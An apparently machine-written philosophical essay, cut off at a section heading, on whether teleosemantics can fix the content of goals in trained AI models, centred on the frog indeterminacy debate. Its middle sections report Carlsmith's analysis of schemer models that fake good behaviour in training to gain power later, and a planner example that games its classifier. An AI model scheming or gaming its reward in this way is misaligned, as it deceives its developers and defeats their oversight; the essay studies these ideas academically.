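# Teleosemantics and the goals of trained AI models: training as the selection process that fixes content

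## Content, function and training: the basic ideas

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about why mental states mean what they mean. In these theories, the content of a belief or desire (what it is about or aims at) depends on functions, which usually come from a history of selection. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed the main versions from the 1980s onward, mostly with animals and humans in mind.

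An artificial neural network also has a history that looks something like selection. During training, a program scores the network's outputs and alters the network little by little to improve the score. If this counts as selection in the relevant sense, and if the trained network has inner states that work like desires, then according to teleosemantics the model's goals are whatever training selected those states for. That answer would bear on a central worry in AI safety, that a model could behave well in training while aiming at something else.

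### Content and error

A thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate. Because mental states have this kind of content, beliefs can be true or false and desires can be satisfied or unsatisfied, depending on both the content and the world. On the same cold, bright morning, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false.

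The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. Philosophers have argued mostly about the second question, since few of them doubt that people have beliefs and desires. For AI models, both questions are open. A goal state is an internal state of an AI model that plays the role of a desire, and a given model may have none.

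Any theory of content has to allow for mistakes. In the encyclopedia's example, someone glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing down a street and mistakes it for a cat slinking past. The brain state that occurs, written CAT, has the content *cat*. Its target, the thing it is applied to on this occasion, is the paper. Since the paper is not a cat, the state misrepresents its target. Many philosophers regard the capacity for such error as essential to representation, because if CAT could never be wrong, it is hard to see what would make it a representation of cats in particular.

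The crude causal theory fails this test. On this theory, a representation stands for whatever causes representations of its type. Cats cause CAT, so CAT stands for cats. But crumpled paper has now caused CAT too, so CAT means *cat or crumpled paper*, and the person in the street made no mistake. By the same reasoning, no apparent mistake counts as one. The disjunction problem is to explain why a state means one thing and not "that thing or whatever else triggers it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. The entry illustrates it with a symbol that both dogs and blows to the head trigger.

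The difficulty arises even when nobody has made a mistake. If Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat, then talk of dogs has caused CAT in Scott, and the crude theory still includes talk of dogs in the content of CAT.

One repair is to count only the occasions on which nothing but the right cause can produce the state. The theorist must then specify those occasions without appealing to content, which rules out describing them as the occasions on which the perceiver gets things right. Defining content by the state's most common cause does not look promising either, because an animal's alarm state can be about predators even if most alarms are false. Functions seem to offer a solution, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, even most of the time.

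### Functions as selected effects

In 1976, Larry Wright proposed an influential analysis of functions, on which the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. For example, the function of hearts is to pump blood, because pumping blood is a consequence of their being there and they are there because they pump blood.

Both halves of the analysis cause problems. If a function must be an actual consequence of the item, a heart too damaged to pump seems to have no function, but we want to say that it has one and is failing to perform it. The condition "there because it does Z" also counts too many consequences as functions. Suppose a man grips a pole, and his grip lets an electric current run through him that prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts electricity, but that is not its function. Wright later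 conceded the case and required that the consequence be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive one.

Other philosophers wrote selection directly into the definition of function. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. In the full definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the function of an item in an organism is to do what earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and that caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype. Inclusive fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies carried by relatives. More generally, a selected-effects function is the effect of a trait or state that explains why things of its type persisted or multiplied.

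This definition makes malfunction easy to understand. An individual heart has its function because of its type, and the type has that function because of what past hearts did. A heart that cannot pump still descends from hearts that spread because they pumped, so pumping is still its function. The same is true of a pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin. If an item's functions were just some of its current dispositions, an item that lost the disposition would lose the function too. Calling such a failure a malfunction compares the item with the history of its type. It does not imply a moral "ought", and a selected-effects function can be harmful to everyone concerned.

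Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and every ancestor whose heart pumped well had a heart that thumped. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, uses this case to show that making the noise is not a function of the heart, because natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping rather than their thumping.

This rests on a distinction that Elliott Sober introduced in 1984 and restates in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait only when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. For example, a sorting toy holds round red marbles and square marbles of another colour, and its filter has round holes. Only the red marbles pass through, so there is selection of red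 marbles, but the selection is for roundness because that is what lets them through. Likewise, there was selection of thumping hearts, but the selection was for pumping.

A trait can also lose a function. The forelimbs of penguins' ancestors spread because they allowed flight, but flight is no longer a function of a penguin's flippers. Several philosophers therefore tie functions to recent selection, which is relevant to networks that developers train in stages.

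Artiga summarises the step from function to content in two claims. A state represents a situation if and only if the mechanism that produces the state has the function of producing it when that situation obtains. The mechanism has that function if and only if selection favoured it because it produced the state in that situation. In the street example, perceptual mechanisms exist, or have their present form, because they produced CAT when cats were present, and crumpled paper played no part in their selection. So CAT means *cat*, and when paper triggers it the mechanism has failed at its function. These two claims concern representations of how things are. For a desire, the natural counterpart of the situation is an outcome that the state helped to bring about.

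### How training works

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The parameters start out roughly random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program feeds in examples, compares each output with a correct answer, and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss, shifts them all a little in the better direction, and repeats this with new examples an enormous number of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Its usual form is *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a random sample of the examples. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether models will fake good behaviour during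 training, stresses that gradient descent responds only to improvements that tiny changes to the parameters can reach.

Developers typically begin with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Afterwards they often use reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, and a person or a program gives them a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. (Carlsmith uses "reward" more loosely, for any feedback signal from which training computes its adjustments.) The reward is a number used by the training program, and the model need not know about it or want it. The reward also need not measure what the developers care about. The intended goal is what the developers want, and the rewarded outcome is what the signal actually scores. For example, if the people who give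 the scores like confident answers, training rewards confidence, whether or not anybody intended that.

### Whether a model's goals have a content to dispute

Suppose that developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects within an episode, the span of time over which training puts pressure on its behaviour. Carlsmith describes several models that would do well. The first has the goal of getting gold coins. The second has a proxy goal, something that closely accompanies gold coins in training. The third has the reward itself as its goal. The fourth, a schemer, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collects coins because it expects good performance to bring it, or other AIs, power later. All four could leave the same training record, so the record is not enough to determine which goal a model has. Some authors doubt that there is always a fact about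 which goal it has.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental and behaviour follows from them. In the simplest version, the model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for planning and action, and changing what is in the slot would redirect the whole engine towards a new goal.

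Goal reductionism is the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, training leaves a model with many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise these as the pursuit of a goal. Belrose and Pope defend this view and add that goals "supervene" on behaviour, meaning that a goal cannot change without a change in what the agent would do in some possible situation. That seems too weak to establish reductionism, because a realist can agree that a different inner goal would lead to different behaviour in some situation and still hold that the goal explains the behaviour.

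Carlsmith's report assumes that models are goal-directed, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a picture of the world. Carlsmith acknowledges that this assumption is not innocuous. The counting argument builds on it. Only rather specific goals would make a non-schemer score well, whereas a huge variety of goals would give a model reason to scheme, and so to score well. Other things equal, then, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies on a looser version and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced goal-directed models trained by baseline methods. Both versions require that goals can differ in content while producing the same behaviour in training.

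Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Far more functions fit a network's training data and fail elsewhere than fit the data and also generalise, so by counting one should expect networks to generalise badly, but they mostly generalise well. Belrose and Pope also deny that goal realism exempts goals from the parallel. If goals really are more fundamental than behaviours, one could perhaps spread one's probabilities evenly over goals without doing so over behaviours. But they argue that a separate goal slot is inefficient, and that even an explicit inner objective may fail to describe what a system does. In their example, a hospital planner generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With more search, it will find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating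 room forever and never operating, but it will not start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The two sides disagree less about goals than one would expect from those numbers. Belrose and Pope quote a passage in which Carlsmith mentions a goal slot, but he is describing an idea found in *some* analyses, and he goes on to doubt that humans are built that way. He thinks it quite likely that models will be "messy", with goals, beliefs, habits and abilities tangled together, and he points out that humans are messy too and still seek power. So a model may have goals even if it has no goal slot.

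According to teleosemantics, there are facts about what a goal state aims at, and they lie partly in the state's history. This exchange mostly passes over that option. Belrose and Pope come near it when they discuss Fodor, who argued that natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at little black dots, and took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they conclude instead that precise inner goals do not exist. But one can also reject Fodor's claim about what selection can favour. Sober, replying to Fodor directly, holds that claims about selection for a trait are causal claims, made true by causal facts in nature just as in the sorting toy. If that is right, selection can favour one property over another that always accompanies it. It is still an open question whether causal facts are fine-grained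 enough to distinguish aiming at flies from aiming at black dots.

Theories of desire divide along similar lines. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the main ones and apply them to language agents, programs that combine a language model with stored memories and plans. For a representationalist, to desire something is to have an inner representation with that content and the right causal powers. One agent they discuss lived in a simulated town, and its description, written in English, included the aim of throwing a Valentine's Day party. The text had a content and steered what the agent did, so on their view the agent meets the representationalist's conditions. This case is unusually easy because English sentences already have a meaning. A representationalist who wants to call a pattern of activity inside a network a desire, when the pattern has no established meaning,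 needs a theory, teleosemantic or otherwise, of what determines its content.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are rational in light of them. The party planner invited every resident to the party and asked what they would like to do there, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that little would unify these conversations without the goal of a party. An interpretationist does not need to know how the agent came to be this way. Interpretationism is close to goal reductionism in its method, but it need not dismiss goals. Dennett counts a system as a believer in the fullest sense if this approach predicts its behaviour well.

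### The thesis in four premises

The claim that training fixes what a model's goals are about depends on four premises, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

1. **The effect for which selection favoured a goal state sets that state's content.** This is teleosemantics applied to goals. Interpretationists will deny it, as will representationalists who prefer another theory of content. It also conflicts with the claim that goals supervene on behaviour, because most teleosemanticists accept that two physically identical beings with different histories can differ in what their states are about.

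2. **Training is selection of the right kind.** Neander's definition mentions ancestors, genotypes and inclusive fitness, and a single network under adjustment has none of these. But her definition was for physiology, and others cast the net wider. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists proposals that derive functions from learning, from conditioning and, in Justin Garson's work, from the mere retention of some items over others without any copying. Philosophers have not agreed where to stop. There is a further complication: a theory that explains content from the ground up cannot help itself to a selector's intentions, and developers choose their reward signals on purpose.

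3. **That selection has a determinate target.** It is not enough that a goal state led to the rewarded outcome. The outcome came with many accompaniments, as pumping comes with thumping, and there has to be a fact about which of them made the difference. The frog and its flies are the standard test of whether selection ever supplies one.

4. **Content fixed in this way explains what the model does.** A model's next output depends on its present parameters and its input (and sometimes a random draw). Training shaped those parameters, but if two different histories had led to the same ones, the model would behave in the same way after either. A defender of the thesis has to say what the content adds to an explanation in terms of the parameters alone. Dretske saw a version of this problem for animals, and in 1988 he kept learning as a requirement only for the kind of content that can explain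 behaviour.

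## Four theories of content tested on the frog

Training can fix what a model's goals are about only if selection has a determinate target, and philosophers have tested that requirement mostly on the frog. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. In the wild this is usually an insect, which the frog eats, but the frog snaps just as readily at a BB pellet. The neural state that links eye to tongue can be called R. If R represents an insect, R is false when a pellet triggers it, but if R represents a small dark moving thing, R is true even though the frog gets no food.

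Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes the history behind R as a sequence of events. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of view and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system responds with R, whose features vary with the position and speed of the image. R makes the frog turn its head and shoot its tongue in a particular direction, the tongue meets the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect. The frog digests it, is more likely to survive and breed, and so passes on the whole mechanism. This is idealised, since real frogs use several visual cues and eat more than flies, but it includes everything the theories use. The theories differ on which part of the sequence gives R its content.

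Teleosemanticists worked out most of their arguments for states like R, which describe the world, and desires need separate treatment.

### Four rules

Fred Dretske's theory starts from indication. A state indicates a condition C if C obtains and, under certain fixed background conditions, the probability of C given the state is one. Nothing can indicate what is not the case, so indication alone cannot account for error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function. The state acquires this function through recruitment. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary, conditioning creates a causal link between an inner state and a movement, and the state comes to cause the movement because it indicates F. From then on, the state has the function of indicating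 F, and so it represents F.

Nothing like this happened during the frog's life, because the link between R and the tongue is innate. One can say instead that natural selection recruited R, but then the rule does not settle what R represents. If the background conditions include the fact that small dark moving things in the frog's habitat are insects, R indicated both insects and small dark moving things, and selection could have recruited it for indicating either. In 1986 Dretske held that only creatures able to learn have states with determinate content, so he would presumably not have counted the snap at the pellet as a clear case of error.

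Ruth Millikan's theory gives more weight to what happens after R occurs. In *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, Millikan (1991) argues that describing how a thinker relates to the world when a representation is true is not enough to explain representation. A state may not fit that description because it is a false representation or because it is not a representation at all, and a theory has to distinguish these cases. Her theory does this by appealing to a history of cooperation. Every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other.

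When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, other beavers dive. Diving helped past beavers when there was danger at that place and time, and wasted their energy when there was not. So a splash means danger at the place and time of the splash, and this rule maps different splashes onto different dangers. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, state that the receiver's function determines what the signal should correspond to.

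More exactly, the content of a representation is a Normal condition for its consumer to perform its function. Millikan calls a condition "Normal", with a capital letter, if it explains how the consumer performed its function on the occasions that led selection to preserve it. Such conditions need not be common. Papineau, whose theory also bases content on the consumer, imagines in *Teleosemantics* (2016) vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm mostly at clouds and aeroplanes. The alarm still means *eagle*, because looking up helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle.

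In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's function is to provide food, and in the past it succeeded when R coincided with food. So R means that there is frog food at a certain place and time, and it is false when the object is a pellet. Past success also required oxygen and gravity, but it would be absurd if R represented those too. Several interpreters exclude them by counting only conditions specific to R, meaning that when R is absent, the frog does not need them and they do not Normally obtain.

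Karen Neander's theory is about what causes R. It covers only sensory and perceptual representations, and it rests on the idea that selection can favour a system for responding to something in a certain way. In her definition, a representation R in a sensory system S has the content *C is present*, and not *some nearer cause is present*, if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured S for producing R in response to C.
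2. If selection also favoured S for producing R in response to a nearer cause, such as the light reflected from C, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's visual pathways respond to a configuration of visible features. This response benefited frogs because things with those features were often nutritious. But no frog's visual system ever reacted to nutritional value itself, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. So R means that something small, dark and moving is there, and it is true when a pellet triggers it. R can still be false, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

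According to Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, published in 2018, a system that represents must bring about some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, and one that also closes them when the light changes just passes. Something must also have stabilised the production of the outcome: natural selection, individual learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own persistence. Shea also allows functions that come from design. Finally, the system must work through inner components that stand in some usable relation to the world, for example by carrying information about a feature of it. Roughly, a component represents the condition whose relation to that component explains how the system achieved the outcome.

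Catching prey presumably qualifies as such an outcome, since the frog adjusts its aim to the prey's position and natural selection has stabilised the result. The frog gets fed because R correlates with insects, or with food, so a pellet would make R false. Shea's theory does not require a clear division between producers and consumers, so it is easier to apply to systems with highly interconnected parts.

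In the table, the verdicts for Dretske and Shea are inferences from their rules.

| Theory | What determines R's content | What R represents | Is R false when a pellet triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What learning or selection recruited R to indicate | Unsettled between an insect and a small dark moving thing (inferred) | Not clearly (inferred) |
| Millikan | The Normal condition for the consumer's success | Frog food | Yes |
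| Neander | The cause to which selection favoured responding | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | The relation to the world that explains a robust, stabilised outcome | An insect or food (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, uses Neander's names for the two tendencies. Low contents concern the perceptible features that trigger R, and high contents concern the features that made the resulting behaviour worthwhile. R will be true on a larger share of the occasions when it occurs if its content is low, but the frog can expect to gain more when R is true if its content is high.

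One might hope to choose between them by asking which kind of detector did more for the frog's ancestors. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why this cannot work. He imagines a creature that eats whatever is orange and round, which in its surroundings usually means a peach. Let *w* be the fitness payoff of each kind of episode. The contribution of a mechanism considered as a detector of F is then

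FC(F) = P(F) · [w(on|F) · P(on|F) + w(off|F) · P(off|F)] + P(not-F) · [w(on|not-F) · P(on|not-F) + w(off|not-F) · P(off|not-F)]

The four terms cover hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The result is the same whether F is *peach* or *orange round thing*. Suppose a frog snaps at 100 specks. Ninety are flies, which add 10 units of fitness each, and ten are pellets, which subtract 1 unit each. If R is a fly detector, the frog has 90 hits that add 900 units and 10 false alarms that subtract 10. If R is a speck detector, the frog has 100 hits that add 8.9 units on average. The total is 890 either way, because redescribing the detector only reclassifies the pellets from false alarms to hits.

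### Three problems under one name

Functional indeterminacy is the objection that selection history fits several descriptions of a function and so does not determine a single content. Philosophers use the name for at least three problems, and solving one may not solve the others.

Jerry Fodor's version, from 1990, is about co-extension. He supposes, unrealistically, that in the frog's habitat all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at small dark moving things would then have been exactly as adaptive as snapping at flies. The mechanism's function can be described as detecting flies or as detecting small dark moving things. If R's content depends on which description somebody prefers, the theory has not explained content in natural terms.

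Neander raised a different problem in 1995, about selection for a whole causal chain. Suppose that a genetic change alters the shape of haemoglobin in some antelopes. Their blood takes up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture. Because they are better fed, they resist disease, escape predators, attract mates and have more offspring. All of these effects helped the trait spread, so which of them is its function? The frog's visual system has a similar history. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and eating them helped it survive and breed. This problem does not depend on perfect co-extension between small dark moving things and food, and would remain if half the specks in the pond were dirt.

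The distance problem arises because a state could be about something near or something more distant. Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that respond to magnetic north and so steer them down to sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This looks like the error in a very simple organism that Dretske had been looking for. But if the magnetosomes' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly. They have made an error only if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. The bacteria can detect the sediment only through the field, so any selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field.

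It would not matter much if bacteria turned out to represent nothing. But a theory based on what states indicate has to explain why a person who sees a chair represents a solid object across the room, and not the light coming from it or the firing of cells in the retina, which also help cause the perception.

Dretske appealed to learning, because a second way of detecting the same distant thing would not settle what the state represents. If the bacteria also had light sensors, one could still say that their inner state represents *magnetic north or reduced light*. But if an animal can go on learning new signs of the same thing without limit, there is no fixed list of near causes that the state has the function of indicating, and the distant thing is the only candidate left. Philosophers dispute whether this works. Peter Schulte suggested to Bergman that the content might simply change whenever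 the list does. The learning requirement also seems too strong, because some innate perceptual systems represent distant objects.

### What "selection for" settles

Most teleosemanticists have answered Fodor with Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. Artiga reconstructs the answer as two counterfactuals. If dark specks had come with pellets instead of flies, the frog's mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism sensitive to red triangles. So the mechanism was selected for tracking flies, and responding to dark specks was just its means of doing so.

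This solves the problem of co-extension, just as it separates the heart's pumping from its thumping. Suppose every fly in the pond also had a harmless mark that no frog could see. The mark would have been present on every successful occasion but made no difference, so R would not be about it.

The chain problem remains, because every link in the chain did make a difference. Fodor's own pair of properties, being a fly and being small, dark and moving, becomes a case of this problem once the coincidence is removed, because frogs found flies by detecting small, dark, moving things.

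Goode and Griffiths extended this style of argument. If flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever was food. Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro accept this step and conclude that R means *food*. But if flies had not increased fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By that reasoning R means *fitness-enhancing thing*, and so does every other representation produced by selection, which is absurd. Artiga argues that both the original reply and this objection misapply Sober's distinction. Even so, the objection is a good reason not to expect counterfactuals alone to identify the right content.

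The distance problem also remains unsolved, since the bacteria tracked the sediment by tracking the field, and both relations contributed to their success. So the causal facts about selection can exclude properties that didn't contribute to success, but a theory needs a further principle to choose among those that did. The same will be true of any training process that counts as selection.

### How specific "frog food" is

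Millikan also appeals to the role of the consumer. Neither reflected light nor a retinal image feeds a frog, so neither can be the condition under which snapping succeeded. This deals with the distance problem for innate as well as learned states. It also gives an answer to the chain problem, because the consumer's function determines which link matters.

But food alone was not enough for success. A frog that ate an infected fly might die, and so might a frog that snapped while a crow stood nearby. Neander argued that on Millikan's rule R must mean something like *food that is not infected, with no crow close by*, with a further condition for everything else that could have gone wrong. She made the same point about male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase contributed to later generations only if it ended with a fertile female who lived long enough to lay eggs that hatched into fertile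 offspring. On Millikan's rule, a male who chased a female that a bat was about to eat would therefore be misrepresenting her.

Millikan replied that the producer also limits the content. On her account, the frog's visual system could have the function of producing states that map onto uninfected food only if it were sensitive to signs that carry information about uninfected food, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries that information. But as Bergman notes, Martínez has argued that producers generally can detect such specific features in the relevant sense of "detect". If carrying information about something only means raising its probability, a moving speck carries information about both food and uninfected food, because it makes both more likely. A stricter standard might require the frog to tell healthy flies from infected ones. But the frog cannot tell food from pellets either,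 so that standard would exclude *food* along with *uninfected food*. Millikan's reply seems to need a standard of sensitivity between these two.

Papineau tries another way to stop the content from growing. He borrows Neander's idea of a specific function, which is the most immediate effect a component is there to produce, at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also helps circulate oxygen, but it shares that function with the lungs, and if no oxygen circulates, the heart may still be doing its job. Likewise, if a frog catches an insect but fails to swallow or digest it, the prey-catching mechanism may not be at fault. So the mechanism's specific function is to catch flying insects, and R means there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

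One could object that R is equally part of the frog's digestive system, which would give it a content about nutrients. Papineau answers that an analysis of feeding first divides it into catching, swallowing and so on, and R appears only in the further analysis of catching. This is a good reason to exclude contents such as *nutrient source* or *reproduction enhancer*, but it does not obviously exclude *non-poisonous flying insect* because, as Bergman points out, no other part of the frog has the job of making sure that its catch is not poisonous.

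### Causal sensitivity and combined contents

Infected flies are not a problem for Neander's theory, because the frog's visual system does not respond to infection. It also does not respond to anything that happens after the catch, so later events cannot be part of R's content. This gives Neander an answer to the chain problem.

Neander also had an argument for preferring low contents. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, every part of it is working as it should, so it seems odd to say that the frog has made an error. Healthy people often make errors, but that is because they learn and draw inferences, and a sound method of inference can still lead to a false conclusion. The frog's response is presumably hard-wired. Papineau rejects the argument's assumption that a trait in a healthy animal cannot fail merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. He seems to be right, since nearly all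 healthy sperm die without fertilising an egg, even though fertilising one is their function. But Neander can still argue from scientific practice, because mainstream theories of vision explain how animals see by supposing that the brain represents surface features such as size and motion before it represents anything deeper.

Her theory risks placing R's content too early in the causal chain. Selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to patterns on the retina as well as to specks, but hardly anyone thinks that R represents the frog's own retina. Her second condition is meant to exclude retinal patterns, because frogs responded to them as a means of responding to specks, and never the reverse. Carolyn Price and Artiga have both questioned whether this condition is consistent with the rest of the theory. The condition clearly could not stand alone, because frogs also responded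 to specks as a means of getting food, so a pure means-end rule would make the content *food*. The theory avoids this result only by requiring that R's content be among R's causes.

That requirement has drawn objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Ganson objects that some visual cues to distance are only statistically related to distance, so Neander cannot explain how animals use them to represent it. Millikan and others add that tomorrow does not cause thoughts about tomorrow. This does not refute Neander's theory, which does not cover such thoughts, but it limits the theory's use here, because a goal is usually directed at something that has not happened yet and so cannot have caused the goal state.

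Nicholas Agar combines the high and low contents. If the frog's mechanism was selected partly because its targets were small, dark and moving, and partly because they were food, then R means *small, dark, moving frog food*. R is false when a pellet triggers it, because a pellet is not food. This content is more faithful to the causal history than either *food* or *small dark moving thing* alone. But Agar's principle sets no obvious limit on which properties to include. If freedom from infection also made a difference to past frogs, it seems to belong in the content as well.

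Martínez also builds the content out of the various candidates, but differently. He takes a natural kind to be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together, and flies are one such kind. The properties that mattered in the frog's history occurred together because they belonged to flies, so R means *fly* and is again false of a pellet.

### Accepting indeterminacy

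None of these proposals has won general agreement, and some philosophers see no need for one that does. Daniel Dennett regards the indeterminacy in cases like the frog's as harmless. In 1998 Papineau argued that animals without beliefs and desires lack states with definite contents, because contents become definite only within a structure of interlocking beliefs and desires. Frogs seem to lack such a structure. One visual channel guides their prey-catching, another guides them around obstacles, and another makes them jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can affect these abilities separately. By 2016 Papineau had changed his mind, because he thought one could assign a specific function directly to the prey-catching mechanism, whether or not the frog has desires.

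Bergman argues from the fact that the two camps disagree even about what a successful theory should predict about the frog. Some want content to make sense of behaviour, which favours *insect* or *food*. Others want it to reflect what the animal can discriminate, which favours *small dark moving thing*. Nobody has found a neutral way to weigh these demands. Bergman concludes that R's content is indeterminate, a view he calls indeterminacy realism. He suggests that R has several contents at once, each corresponding to a real fact about its history. Disagreement alone would be weak evidence for this, since philosophers also disagree about questions that have answers, but it counts for more here because Bergman can say what each camp has got right.

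This indeterminacy has limits. Nobody thinks that R represents distant helicopters. Bergman contrasts the indeterminacy with Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules, in which any future use of a word fits its past use under some rule. If teleosemantics led to that result, it would eliminate meaning altogether. Bergman thinks it does not, because the rule for R has to help explain why past frogs succeeded.

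In his later paper Bergman admits that strange rules can pass this test too. Under one such rule, R represents insects until some future date, when a researcher will start rewarding frogs with food for catching BB pellets, and represents pellets after that. Every past success fits this rule. Bergman excludes it by distinguishing natural from artificial resemblances between cases, a distinction he thinks many areas of philosophy need anyway. Martínez has a less contrived example. Suppose that a speck triggers R but moves too fast for any frog to catch. Several rules for R agree about all the specks that frogs did catch but differ about this one, so past success gives no reason to prefer one of them. A similar difficulty could arise whenever developers use a trained network on inputs quite unlike its training inputs.

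The later paper also proposes two criteria for judging a theory that tolerates indeterminacy. Such a theory gives conditions for having each content, and it is indeterminate if some representation meets the conditions for two or more contents. Bergman calls the resulting set of contents the representation's indeterminacy profile. A theory is extensionally adequate if it accounts for the contents that people attribute before they have any theory, and theoretically adequate if it accounts for the roles that content plays. Bergman lists three roles: content sets a standard that a representation can fail to meet, it makes sense of the behaviour that the representation produces, and the representation carries information about it.

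Bergman proposes that each content in the profile sets its own standard of correctness. When a pellet triggers R, R is correct relative to the speck content and incorrect relative to the insect content, and there is no further question of whether it is correct overall. This conflicts with the common view that truth is all or nothing. Bergman responds by separating a representation's correctness from truth, but he concedes that he must then explain how people use sentences to attribute truth.

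He has less trouble with the other two roles. The frog's snap makes more sense if an insect is there than if a mere speck is there, and R is better evidence of a speck than of an insect. The two contents are compatible, so a profile that includes both tells us more about R than either would alone. (A profile that contained *insect* and *no insect* would be useless.)

The extensional criterion is harder to meet. Bergman can explain why researchers who study ecological success attribute one content to R while those who study visual processing attribute another. It is less clear why both groups attribute a single definite content at all, and he suggests they are using a convenient shorthand. His bare version of teleosemantics also includes *retinal image* in the profile, and he does not decide whether to accept that or tighten the theory.

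Vagueness was originally an important part of his case. Words like "tall" and "bald" seem indeterminate but are perfectly useful, so he argued that R's indeterminacy need not be a problem. By 2024 he no longer thought the comparison supported his view. A profile for "tall" would have to be a sharply bounded set of exact heights, and vague words do not seem to have any sharp boundaries.

Artiga notes that anyone who accepts indeterminate content for frogs will find it very difficult to keep it out of more complex creatures, whose states do seem to have specific contents. Bergman replies with the example of a frog that can learn. After swallowing a few hard pellets, this frog comes to ignore any speck that follows the pop of a BB gun. If R meant *small dark moving thing*, learning would have made the frog worse at representing, because it now fails to register some small dark moving things.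 It is more natural to say that R meant *fly*, or *something edible*, all along, and that the frog has become better at recognising it. Similarly, when a state can combine with many others to produce many kinds of behaviour, its content cannot be whatever makes one particular behaviour succeed. A belief that there is water in the stream can guide drinking, washing or fishing, and all of these uses Normally depend on there being water in the stream.

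Bergman calls this argument somewhat impressionistic, and he later acknowledged overlooking a difficulty Martínez raises about beliefs on remote matters, such as whether there was food inside a volcano during an eruption. But if the argument is broadly right, how determinate a state's content is depends on how many ways the system can arrive at the state and how many uses it has for it, as well as on the history of selection. Two networks trained with the same reward could then differ in how determinate their contents are, if one used a state only to trigger a fixed response and the other used it in open-ended planning.

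## Desires and what satisfies them

Planning requires a goal, and people's goals come from their desires. A desire has a satisfaction condition, which is the state of affairs that would fulfil it. A desire is not true or false, so someone who wants ice-cream and has none has made no mistake. A theory of content for desires has to explain which state of affairs would satisfy a given desire.

The disjunction problem also arises for desires, but from their many effects rather than from the many causes a belief can have. Wanting ice cream leads people to eat ice cream, but it also leads them to spend money and spoil their dinner. If a desire were for whatever it brings about, it would be for all of these. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, uses selection to single out one effect.

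### The effect a desire is there to produce

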